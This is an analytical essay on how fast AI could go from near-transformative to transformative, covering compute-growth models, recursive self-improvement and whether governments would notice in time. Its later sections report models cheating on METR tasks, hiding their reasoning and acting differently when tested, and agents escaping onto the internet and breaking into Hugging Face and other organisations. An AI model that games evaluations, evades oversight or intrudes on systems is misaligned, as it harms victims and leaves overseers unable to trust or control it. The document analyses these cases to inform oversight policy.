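Effective compute has grown much faster than Davidson assumed. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) uses Epoch AI data to estimate growth of about 12x a year, compared with about 2.5x in the original interactive version of Davidson's model. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives a similar comparison, 10.7x against an expected 3.6x. Most of the difference came from better algorithms, which made training about three times as efficient each year, compared with a forecast of 1.3 times.

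The low forecast came from an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra, which Davidson built on. Cotra relied mainly on a study that measured how much less computation researchers needed each year to match a 2012 image-recognition program. Later research found that measured progress in algorithms can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. The image-recognition task was an easy one, and developers had already made most of the possible gains on it. The growth factor in the formula therefore depends on which task researchers use to measure it.

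With Davidson's gap of 10,000 and no help from AI, growth of 3.6x a year gives an interval of 7.2 years, and growth of 10.7x gives 3.9. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden put recent growth at about 10x a year, close to the faster figure. In Davidson's 2023 simulation, AI's help with research shortened the interval from 12 years to five. The same proportional reduction would shorten four years to less than two.

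That last step is crude. Crox estimates that by about 2030 each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to sustain the current growth in computation, so he built a slowdown into his scenarios. Developers who already have a large share of the world's chips will also have less room to expand when they start to cross the gap. Even so, Davidson probably assigned too much probability to long intervals in 2023, unless the gap is wider than he thought.

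Crox also changed the estimate of where the gap lies. He assumed that the systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which he admitted was hard to support with evidence, and he kept Davidson's assumption that six orders of magnitude separate 1% automation from 100%. This lowered the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 operations. Together with the faster growth, it moved the estimated date of full automation from 2040 to about 2030. Crox did not change the width of the gap between 20%-AI and 100%-AI, so his result is new evidence only about how fast AI would cross it.

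The newer *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) extrapolates from time horizons, the length of software task that AI can complete, rather than from comparisons with the brain. Its main milestones are an "automated coder", which could replace a developer's entire programming staff, and superintelligence. The model gave a 26% chance of getting from the first to the second within a year and 43% within three years. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind it, raised these by judgement to 30% and 60%. An automated coder would already be near-transformative, and superintelligence lies beyond the transformative threshold, so the interval would be shorter than the time between these milestones unless it began well before the automated coder, in which case it could be longer. Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo trusts the model less on how fast takeoff will be than on when it will happen.

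### Deployment takes longer

These estimates all concern capability takeoff. Davidson expected impact takeoff to be slower if AI does what people intend. He thought businesses would take about ten years to go from using AI in 20% of economic tasks to using it in more than 95%, while AI's ability to do those tasks would grow by the same amount in about three years. He expected slower adoption because new technologies usually take decades to affect economic growth, workers and companies who stood to lose would try to block the change, and people would be reluctant to hand over important decisions even to AI with a good safety record.

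Davidson was not confident in this. A developer might keep its best systems for its own research and then suddenly release far more capable ones. Once AI that did not share human aims could overpower people, its impact could also grow faster than its abilities had. He gave a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy, equivalent to automating about 6% of cognitive tasks, when the first system capable of disempowering humanity appeared.

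Slow deployment would therefore help with only some responses. Governments could use much of the ten years to retrain workers, since most people would still have their jobs when 100%-AI arrived. But they would have only the three years to put safety rules in place before anyone trains such a system.

### The case for decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on their paper, Narayanan distinguishes invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, such as a code editor that uses a language model. In diffusion, people adopt the products and adapt to them. He sees a big gap between models and products, and argues that tests of a model do not show whether a product is useful.

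Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that invention depends on what developers learn from use. If they are right, slow adoption would lengthen the interval as well as impact takeoff. The essay *Lab vs. Life* examines their argument by comparing two AI systems. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve by practising, but they have to practise on real roads, and this took more than two decades.

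Much of what an AI would need to know for other jobs is similarly hard to get without deployment. Companies keep valuable knowledge secret, and employees often haven't written down what they know about how their organisation works. A sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in actual hospitals. To go beyond existing human knowledge, AI might need experiments on people or institutions, such as drug trials or changes in economic policy, and societies will limit how quickly anyone can run those.

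In Davidson's formula, a 30-year interval with a gap of 10,000 implies that effective compute grows by only 36% a year, though it has recently grown about tenfold a year. At tenfold growth, a 30-year interval would need a gap of 10^30. Narayanan and Kapoor do not have to accept either assumption, because they can deny that more effective compute reliably produces the abilities that matter outside the laboratory. If they are right, developers could cross Davidson's gap on schedule and still have a system that could not do most jobs.

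### Physical experiments

The pharmaceutical researcher Hendrik Luuk makes a related argument about science. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates agents that make discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. A more intelligent agent chooses better hypotheses, but each test takes the same time whoever runs it. With probability β the agent picks the best available hypothesis, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the hypotheses would lead to progress, its chance of a productive test is

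*β + (1 − β) r*

If one hypothesis in ten is productive, each test has a 0.19 chance of success for an ordinary agent with β = 0.1 and a 0.91 chance for a far more intelligent agent with β = 0.9, so the intelligent agent progresses 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage cannot exceed nine times (0.9 ÷ 0.1), however rare productive hypotheses become. If a technology needs 100 successful tests and each test takes a month, the intelligent agent needs about nine years and the ordinary one needs 44. If each test takes an hour, the intelligent agent finishes in under five days.

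In Luuk's simulation, even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in a physical laboratory, and 9.4 when they were fast, as in software. The simulation illustrates the argument but is not independent evidence for it, because Luuk assumed that intelligence cannot shorten a test. He describes it as a stress test, not a model of real AI systems, and it leaves out races between competitors. He also acknowledges the objection that automated laboratories could shorten experiments.

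His conclusion is also weaker than it may sound to a government. He argues against a takeoff lasting minutes, days or a couple of weeks, and by "slow" he means months to years. Davidson's three years would count as slow, though many laws and treaties take longer.

### AI research needs little diffusion

Both arguments are weakest for AI research. Developers can use a new system in their own work as soon as they have trained it, without finding customers or persuading a regulator. They know the tasks well, can often check the results quickly, and benefit directly if the research speeds up. For these reasons, Davidson expected impact takeoff within AI research to follow capability takeoff closely, even if the rest of the economy lagged by years. Luuk likewise treats purely digital fields, where experiments run at the speed of computers, as the main exception to his argument.

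*Lab vs. Life* also describes how AI capabilities might spread from the laboratory to other fields. An AI that became extremely good at programming might develop general skills, such as planning and managing a long project, that let it learn other work with little feedback. Companies that adopted such systems early could also outcompete more cautious ones and force them to adopt the systems too.

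AI research would still face delays, because large training runs take months and new chip factories take years. Skill at AI research might also fail to carry over to medicine or law, although a system that cannot do every job could still be transformative through science alone. The interval could therefore be short if AI becomes transformative through AI research, which depends on how much AI can speed up that research. It could be long if AI has to learn professions one at a time by being used in each.

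### Seven months in cyber capability

OpenAI's records contain one dated interval between two levels of ability in a single field. The company grades dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, which ranks "Critical" above "High". It first treated a model as High in cyber capability when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, 208 days, or about seven months, later.

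Neither date shows exactly when a model gained the ability in question. OpenAI applied the High label to GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution, so the model may not have reached that level, in which case the true interval was shorter. Astra must have had its abilities before OpenAI finished assessing them, and the company had already said on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level. Another developer's model could have reached either level earlier. The levels are also OpenAI's own, and it did not design them to measure progress towards transformative AI.

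Running the formula backwards shows that the seven months imply little about other intervals. If effective compute was growing tenfold a year, it grew by a factor of about 3.7 between the two dates. That would make the gap from High to Critical about 2,700 times smaller than the one Davidson guessed for 20%-AI to 100%-AI. This comparison assumes that the improvement came from effective compute alone, and it doesn't show whether Davidson's gap is too wide or OpenAI's two levels are close together.

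Hacking is also a field where AI should improve unusually fast, because a program can try an attack on a simulated network, see immediately whether it worked, and try again thousands of times without waiting for customers or patients. A clinical trial, by contrast, can last longer than the time between OpenAI's two announcements.

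## How AI that does AI research could shorten the interval

Dividing the gap in effective compute by a steady growth rate overstates the interval if AI speeds up that growth. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would bring about an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now often call this recursive self-improvement, but METR (2026), a group that tests AI systems, found that researchers disagree about what the term covers. Some apply it to any use of AI to improve AI, which has been happening for years. Others reserve it for AI that improves itself without people, or for a feedback loop strong enough to keep progress accelerating. Only the last of these could shorten the interval from years to months.

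### How the loop works

1. Developers use an AI system in their own research, to write code, run experiments or choose which experiments to run.
2. The research produces better algorithms, so developers get more capable AI from the same chips.
3. The new system does more research than the old one, or better research. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more copies of it.
4. Developers put the new system to work on the next improvement, which is usually harder to find because the easy ones have gone.

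*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that step 4 can slow progress more than step 3 speeds it up, even when AI does all the work. An intelligence explosion therefore might not follow once machines can design machines, although I. J. Good thought it "unquestionably" would.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff copied short pieces of code from chatbots between 2023 and 2025, and from 2025 let agents write and edit whole files. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

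*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes two feedback loops besides the software loop. Research in one sector can make research in another more productive, as when AI helps to design chips, and higher output can pay for more research. Both can strengthen the software loop, but they are slower, because building a chip factory takes much longer than installing a better algorithm.

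### When progress accelerates and when it fades

The outcome depends on a number that researchers call r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time software efficiency doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But each doubling also takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, so

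*time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2*

With r = 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research as the last, so a workforce twice as large takes 1.35 times as long to complete it. With r = 1.5, each doubling needs 1.59 times as much research and takes 0.79 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the series runs as follows.

| Doubling of software efficiency | Months if r = 0.7 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 1.5 |
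|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 8.1 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Third | 10.9 | 6 | 3.8 |
| Fourth | 14.6 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Fifth | 19.7 | 6 | 2.4 |
| All of the first ten | 321 | 60 | 26 |

Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times more efficient, take 27 years if r is 0.7 and just over two years if r is 1.5. If r stayed at 1.5, the formula would also give an infinite number of doublings within 29 months, which is impossible, so r has to fall at some point. How much software improves before r falls matters as much as r's starting value.

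Early in the series, outsiders would find it hard to tell a loop with r = 1.5 from a loop with r = 1, because after two doublings the first is only about five weeks ahead. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using a "recursive reproduction number", which resembles the number of people each infected person goes on to infect. When this number is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. In that model, AI can pass the threshold before any acceleration is visible, and progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1.

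### Forethought's estimates of r

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated r by comparing how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. Software had probably improved faster, which puts r above 1. They therefore thought the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce far more advanced ones within months, without new chips.

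In their follow-up for Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden used a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a midpoint of 1.2. They assumed that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, and that software could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits. They gave about a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, including gains from both chips and software, so three years is roughly a thousandfold gain in effective compute.

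Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, object that the data cannot support a firm value of r. Counting published papers is one way to measure research on language models, but it misses ideas borrowed from the rest of AI. If the effort behind those ideas grew faster than the effort counted, the true r is lower than the estimate. Their own estimates of r fell on both sides of 1, so they could not establish or rule out a runaway loop.

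The estimates also come from a period when researchers had more computing power to experiment with every year. A loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips would not have that help. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. If AI researchers become a hundred times more numerous while experimental computing stays the same, the gain depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments:

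- If labour and experiments each have a weight of one half and can substitute for each other moderately well, research effort rises tenfold (100^0.5).
- If they substitute poorly, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, research effort only doubles.
- If every idea needs a fixed amount of experimental computing, research effort does not rise at all.

In the moderate case, doubling the workforce multiplies research effort by only 1.41. Each software doubling at r = 1.5 would then take 12% longer than the last, and r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. Forethought replies that developers could work around the shortage of computing, for example by using better algorithms to reduce the computing some experiments need, or by testing ideas on small models instead of large ones. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite research finding that algorithms had improved efficiency by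 about 2.5x a year at the largest scale and only 1.5x at small scale, so small experiments might miss the improvements that matter most. An attempt to measure how well labour can replace experimental computing was inconclusive, so the assumption that it can do so well enough is the weakest point in the case for a very fast loop.

Retraining looks like a less serious obstacle. Training a system from scratch takes months, which would limit the speed of a loop that needed a new system at every step. Eth and Davidson found possible ways round this too. If software becomes ten times more efficient, a developer could train an equally capable system in a tenth of the time, or use about three times as much effective compute and finish in about a third of the time. But gains used to shorten training are not available for making systems better, so retraining slows the loop even if it does not stop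 it.

The assumption about limits is harder to defend, because nobody has a way to measure how much better software can get. Some parts of it have obvious limits. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that code already using half of a chip's capacity can improve only twofold. They also show how a component that AI doesn't improve can limit the overall gain. Suppose two processes each account for half the computation needed for training, and AI cuts the computation for one of them by a factor of a thousand. The total falls by just under half, and further work on that process achieves almost nothing. They expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which AI rapidly improves whatever is easy to check, and progress then stalls until AI can help with something else.

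### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project builds some of these limits into its timelines and takeoff model. The model's median time from an automated coder to superintelligence is more than three years, or less than three with Lifland's adjustment. In between, AI has to become better than the best people at "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them.

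Taste matters because automated coding removes only one bottleneck. Once AI writes the code, the computing power available for experiments limits how much research a company can do, and a researcher with better taste gets more from each experiment. In the model, better taste alone can keep progress accelerating only if taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. If it does, superintelligence may follow the automated coder within months. Otherwise, developers have to wait for more chips, and the same step can take many years.

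There is little direct evidence about AI's research taste. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. The lead is modest, and the comparison covered only a selected set of decisions. Such a test may not capture mistakes about which research direction to pursue for a year, which may do the most damage.

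### What laboratories measured in 2026

AI companies published several other measurements of their own research in 2026, and Cunningham and colleagues collected some of them. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure for the work that AI completes with only high-level supervision. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes an OpenAI chart of its researchers' spending on AI.

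| Measurement | Earlier value | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI | Low single digits, January 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 2024 level | About 8 times as many, second quarter of 2026 |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used by internal coding agents | Level six months before | 100 times as large, July 2026 |
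| Median daily spending on AI per OpenAI researcher | Near $0, February 2026 | About $600, late August 2026 |

All of these figures measure how much the companies use AI. A company could write eight times as much code and still discover new algorithms no faster than before. Willison guesses that OpenAI's spending jumped when its employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the jump suggests that the tool was better but doesn't show what the researchers achieved with it.

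Anthropic's 26% comes closest to measuring automation, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure also does not translate directly into speed. In a simple calculation, if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the staff it freed moved to the other 74%, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). On the same assumptions, AI would have to do 50% of the work to double the speed and 90% to raise it tenfold. Sarma and colleagues suggest 50% as the level at which governments should revise any plans that assume AI is a long way off.

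Consistent with that arithmetic, Anthropic's September system card found no sustained twofold acceleration that the company could attribute to AI. Even 1.35 may be too high, because Claude may lead the easier work, or work that nobody would have done otherwise. But under the same formula, a modest speedup today could be followed by a much larger one. Going from 0% to 26% adds about a third to the speed of research, while going from 74% to 100% would remove human labour as a limit.

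Surveys give larger numbers. Technical workers whom METR surveyed in early 2026 thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's researchers estimated that it made them about four times as productive. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, and an earlier METR experiment found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. In tests, models beat people given 8 to 40 hours to optimise software, but they often fail at complex debugging.

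The technologist Ramez Naam went further in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), reading OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, heavier use of AI has not yet much improved AI's ability to do such tasks, which the loop depends on most. His criticism is a stronger argument against treating the adoption figures as proof of acceleration than against expecting acceleration later, since AI could keep failing at whole research tasks until it can do every step in them.

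### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to turn such measurements into a test. They ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the human workforce and the supply of chips stopped growing. In their model it would if

*return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1*

The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index. The return to research corresponds to r, and they set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had each roughly tripled every year. They set the last term at 6.5, so ten times more effective compute adds about 15 points. This fits the index's recent rise of 14 to 16 points a year, while effective compute grew about tenfold. The loop therefore sustains itself if the middle term exceeds 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index makes AI research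 about 15% more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. If AI now makes them four times as productive, each point raised their productivity by about 9% (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The loop would then have a little over half the strength it needs. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, so their estimate very likely overstates the loop's strength.

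This conclusion is sensitive to the return to research. They list a newer estimate that algorithms across the whole development process improve tenfold a year. If research inputs only tripled each year, the return would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, so 9% would exceed it. With a twofold productivity gain, each point is worth only 4%, and the loop falls short of the threshold on either estimate. Research inputs may also have grown faster than that since OpenAI and others began to run coding agents on a large scale, which would lower the return again.

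The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the value of each point has been rising. Suppose, for illustration, that the first eight points made engineers 1.2 times as productive and the next eight multiplied that by 3.33. The average would still be 9%, but the recent points would be worth 16% each, which would already pass the test. In a METR note, two of the economists behind the calculation call it "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The result is evidence against a runaway loop over that period as a whole, but weak evidence about the next year.

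Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some abilities. In one version of the model, AI rapidly gets better at mathematics, software and optimising algorithms, but improves much more slowly at less tidy work because training data for it is scarce. AI could then transform mathematics while leaving most jobs unchanged. Whether that would end the interval depends on which of Karnofsky's descriptions of transformative AI applies.

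### The September 2026 paper

Chan and colleagues take the possibility of a runaway loop more seriously. The group of 22 includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They argue that a few thousand people now do the research behind the most advanced systems, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese press account, reports that past data from three areas of AI research give an r of about 1.2 to 1.9. It adds that if AI research became fully automated and such returns continued, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

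The simple model gives similar results. If software is improving tenfold a year when AI takes over and r is 1.5, progress becomes ten times as fast after 14 months. If software is improving only threefold a year, this takes 30 months. Changing r matters about as much: with software improving tenfold a year at the start, it takes 28 months if r is 1.2 and 10 months if r is 1.9. The published figure therefore follows from its assumptions, and the dispute is about whether AI can do all of the research and whether r stays above 1 if experimental computing doesn't grow as fast as research labour. Going from thousands of researchers to millions increases labour a thousandfold, but if labour and experiments each have a weight of one half and experimental computing stays fixed, research effort increases only 32-fold.

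InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek press account of the paper, reports that the researchers think hardware limits, the difficulty of automating everything and diminishing returns, among other things, could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. The paper therefore argues for preparing for an explosion, and its estimate is conditional. The signatories' seniority adds little to the evidence for r, because the historical data are of the same kind that Ho and Whitfill criticised. Their signatures do show that senior people at companies with access to internal results find the scenario credible, although they signed in a personal capacity and their employers stand to gain if investors believe it.

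The date of full automation is also uncertain. Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gave a more than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. According to a Korean press account, 정's *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* (2026), the September paper said that within two years AI could do most research projects that take people months. People METR surveyed in August 2025 were more cautious about the consequences. The median chance they gave that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029 was 20% among experts and 8% among forecasters with a strong record.

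### What the loop does to the interval

The estimates of r describe AI that does all the research, while the interval begins when AI can do a substantial part of it. Until AI does all of it, the work that people still do limits the pace. Davidson's 10,000-fold gap would take four years to cross at tenfold growth a year. As a rough illustration, suppose that software provides half of each year's growth in orders of magnitude, and that AI's share of AI research rises evenly from 20% to 100% as developers cross the gap. If software progress speeds up in inverse proportion to the share that people still do, the crossing takes 2.1 years. If scarce experiments mean that research effort rises only with the square root of that speed-up, it takes 2.9 years. Both figures ignore that faster research also uses up easy ideas faster, so the real saving would be smaller unless AI researchers were also much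 better than people.

Most of the time saved comes at the end of the interval. In the 2.1-year case, the first half of the gap takes about 18 months, the second half takes less than 8, and the last quarter takes about 2. A government that recognised near-transformative AI only when developers were halfway across the gap would have lost 70% of the interval.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe what a period of rapid technological change might be like for institutions that cannot speed up. They imagine a century of such change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. They expect something close to this once AI can replace human researchers, because total research effort now grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's contribution to cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's.

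None of this justifies cutting the earlier estimates by half again. Davidson's 2023 simulation and the later figure of less than two years both already allow for AI's help with research. The newer results change that estimate in different ways:

- **Laboratories' measurements** say more about when the interval starts than about its length. If 20% of AI research counts as substantial and Anthropic's ratings are sound, the interval had begun by August 2026.
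- **Cunningham and colleagues' calculation** is a reason not to expect an interval of weeks while the loop stays as weak as it was on average in 2025 and early 2026. It gives no reason to expect more than the two to four years in the calculation above.
- **The estimates of r above 1** should move some probability from intervals of several years to intervals of about a year or less. They apply in full only after AI has taken over the research, and the shortage of experimental computing could cancel them, so a modest shift is enough.
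- **The AI Futures model** supports a wide range in place of a single shorter figure, because it allows both a jump to superintelligence within a year and a wait of more than three.

A central estimate of about two years, with a substantial chance of less than one, fits this evidence better than five years or a few weeks. If the interval began in August 2026 and Clark's date for full automation is right, the interval could last at most about 28 months, unless AI that can build its own successor is still not enough to transform the world.

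## Whether the systems would be seen and recognised in time

Even if the interval lasts about two years, governments can respond to near-transformative AI only after people with the power to act know it exists. Those people might learn of it late, or have to choose between experts who disagree about what it means.

### Four steps to recognition

Recognition takes four steps, and each can add delay:

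1. **The developer measures the ability.** A company can train a system without finding out what it can do, because the tests are too easy or the system does not show its full ability on them.
2. **Outsiders learn of it.** The company may keep the system, or the test results, to itself.
3. **Experts agree on what it means.** Researchers can accept a result and still disagree about whether transformative AI is close.
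4. **Officials accept it.** Ministers have to believe the experts enough to put AI ahead of other business.

In September, Anthropic published its August 2026 estimate of how much of its research Claude leads, so measurement and disclosure took a few weeks. But experts still disagree about whether such figures show that research is speeding up.

Suppose, for illustration, that the four steps take 1, 3, 8 and 4 months of a 24-month interval. That would leave governments 8 months to respond. Immediate disclosure by companies would add 3 months, but officials could add 8 by acting without waiting for experts to agree.

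### What developers can measure

METR's "time horizon" is the best-known measure of how much work AI can do alone. METR gives a model tasks that take skilled people different amounts of time, then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This works only if the model fails enough of the tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 16 hours.

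Cheating makes a model's abilities even harder to measure. In June, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the tasks on which the model cheated. Evaluators who count a cheated task as a failure may miss an ability that the model has but did not need to use, while those who count it as a success may credit the model with work it cannot do.

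The highest of these figures is about 25 times the lowest. Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* that time horizons double roughly every four months. At that rate, a 25-fold difference amounts to about 18 months of progress, or most of a two-year interval.

The uncertainty also affects any rule for when governments should act. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink their plans once AI can complete several-week software projects without help. METR's two lower estimates put GPT-5.6 Sol below 80 hours, or two working weeks, while its highest estimate put the model far above that.

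Longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but they take a lot of work to make. If ten people each attempted 20 tasks of 80 hours, they would work 16,000 hours, or about eight years of one person's time. With horizons doubling every four months, models would go from the old ceiling of 16 hours to the new one of 80 hours in about nine months.

Other tests go out of date too. Sarma and colleagues report that AI systems often reach the maximum scores on leading benchmarks within two years, and that test questions have leaked into training data. They also consider annual assessments too slow if transformative abilities could appear in the late 2020s. With yearly checks, a new ability would go unnoticed for six months on average, a quarter of a two-year interval. They recommend tracking several indicators continuously, including researchers' accounts of how much AI helps them. Osborne and Barez (2026),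 in *Expert Comment*, also call for better tools to evaluate the safety of advanced AI.

A model that detects a test may also hold back an ability, or follow rules that it would break in ordinary use. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, and good behaviour during a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Evaluators could look for signs of this in a model's reasoning. But according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks that the latest and most capable models increasingly conceal their thoughts.

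### Systems that only the developer has seen

A company can use a new system in its own work before anyone outside knows it exists. Two of the summer's incidents involved such systems. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the models in a series of breaches at Anthropic was also internal. Outsiders learned what these internal models could do because the models had broken into other organisations' computers.

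Internal use matters most for AI research. In the earlier 2.1-year calculation, developers crossed the last 25% of the gap to transformative AI in about two months. A company that used each system internally for three months before release could reach transformative AI before outsiders saw the system it had at the start of those two months.

Sarma and colleagues think that AI companies are best placed to track how much of their research is done by AI, and that outsiders' estimates from indirect signs would be far less reliable. But if one company published these figures on its own, it might help its competitors or attract regulators' attention, so they suggest that companies agree on common measurements, perhaps with government help.

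Existing rules give governments only some of this information.

| Rule or commitment | What companies must do or have promised | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | Publish a report when they release a new frontier model; if they are large, also send a state office regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use; report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery | Public notice that an internal system exists; most incidents that injure nobody |
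| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Incidents before 2027 |
| The European Union's AI Act | Assess the risks of the most capable general-purpose models and report serious incidents without undue delay | Most systems that a company uses only internally |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges of September 2026 | Keep outside evaluators permanently on site | Companies that have made no such pledge |

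California's law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An AI agent that broke into a company and injured nobody might fit none of them. The 15 days for reporting an incident also start only when the developer discovers it, so a company that found a three-month-old breach would still have the full 15 days.

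The pledges on evaluators could do more to speed up recognition, because evaluators on site could see systems before release. How much governments learned would depend on what the evaluators were allowed to tell them. Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, doubts that voluntary commitments are enough, because a company that holds back alone lets its rivals pull ahead.

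None of these rules requires a company to tell the public how much of its AI research is done by AI. A government could therefore receive every report it was entitled to and still not know that the interval had begun.

### How long the incidents of 2026 stayed hidden

Several incidents in 2026 have dates for both the event and its disclosure. The delays below run from the first day of each incident.

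| Incident | When it happened | When others learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July | 5 days |
| The same attack, traced to its source | 11–13 July | OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July | 9 days |
| The same attack, investigated from outside | 11–13 July | METR published its findings on 26 August | 46 days |
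| OpenAI agents get onto the internet | May | OpenAI gave a public account at the end of July | 2–3 months |
| Incident at the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | 18 June | The Australian government learned of it on 10 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July | Up to 3–4 months |

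News of the Hugging Face attack came out quickly because the victim noticed it. According to DT Next's *Loss of control*, the agents had been on the internet unnoticed for days before they attacked the company, which suspected something unusual and contacted the FBI. Anthropic then reviewed its own systems and found that its models had broken into three other organisations. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion or kept quiet, the public might have learned of both the attack and Anthropic's breaches much later.

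Tang notes that, according to the incident report, cheating had happened before but came to light only when an outside company was harmed. Hundreds of agents took part, and none tried to alert a human. The May date comes from Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien's (2026) post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which marks a year since the book of the same name. They add that people didn't learn until August how much worse the events had been than OpenAI's first statements implied. They campaign against building superintelligence and have an interest in making the companies look evasive, but the gap between OpenAI's first account and METR's findings supports them on this point.

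These delays are only a proxy for how long it takes to recognise a capability. An incident has a date and often a victim who can report it, while a new ability may have neither. The table also leaves out any incidents that are still hidden, which would have the longest delays. On the other hand, companies have a commercial reason to announce what their models can do and none to announce a break-in, so they may disclose some abilities faster than incidents. The table gives little information about how long experts and officials need once they have the facts.

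### The "no fire alarm" argument

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) gives reasons to think that experts will not agree in time. He starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students who were with two actors pretending not to care. In five of eight groups of three students, nobody reacted or reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

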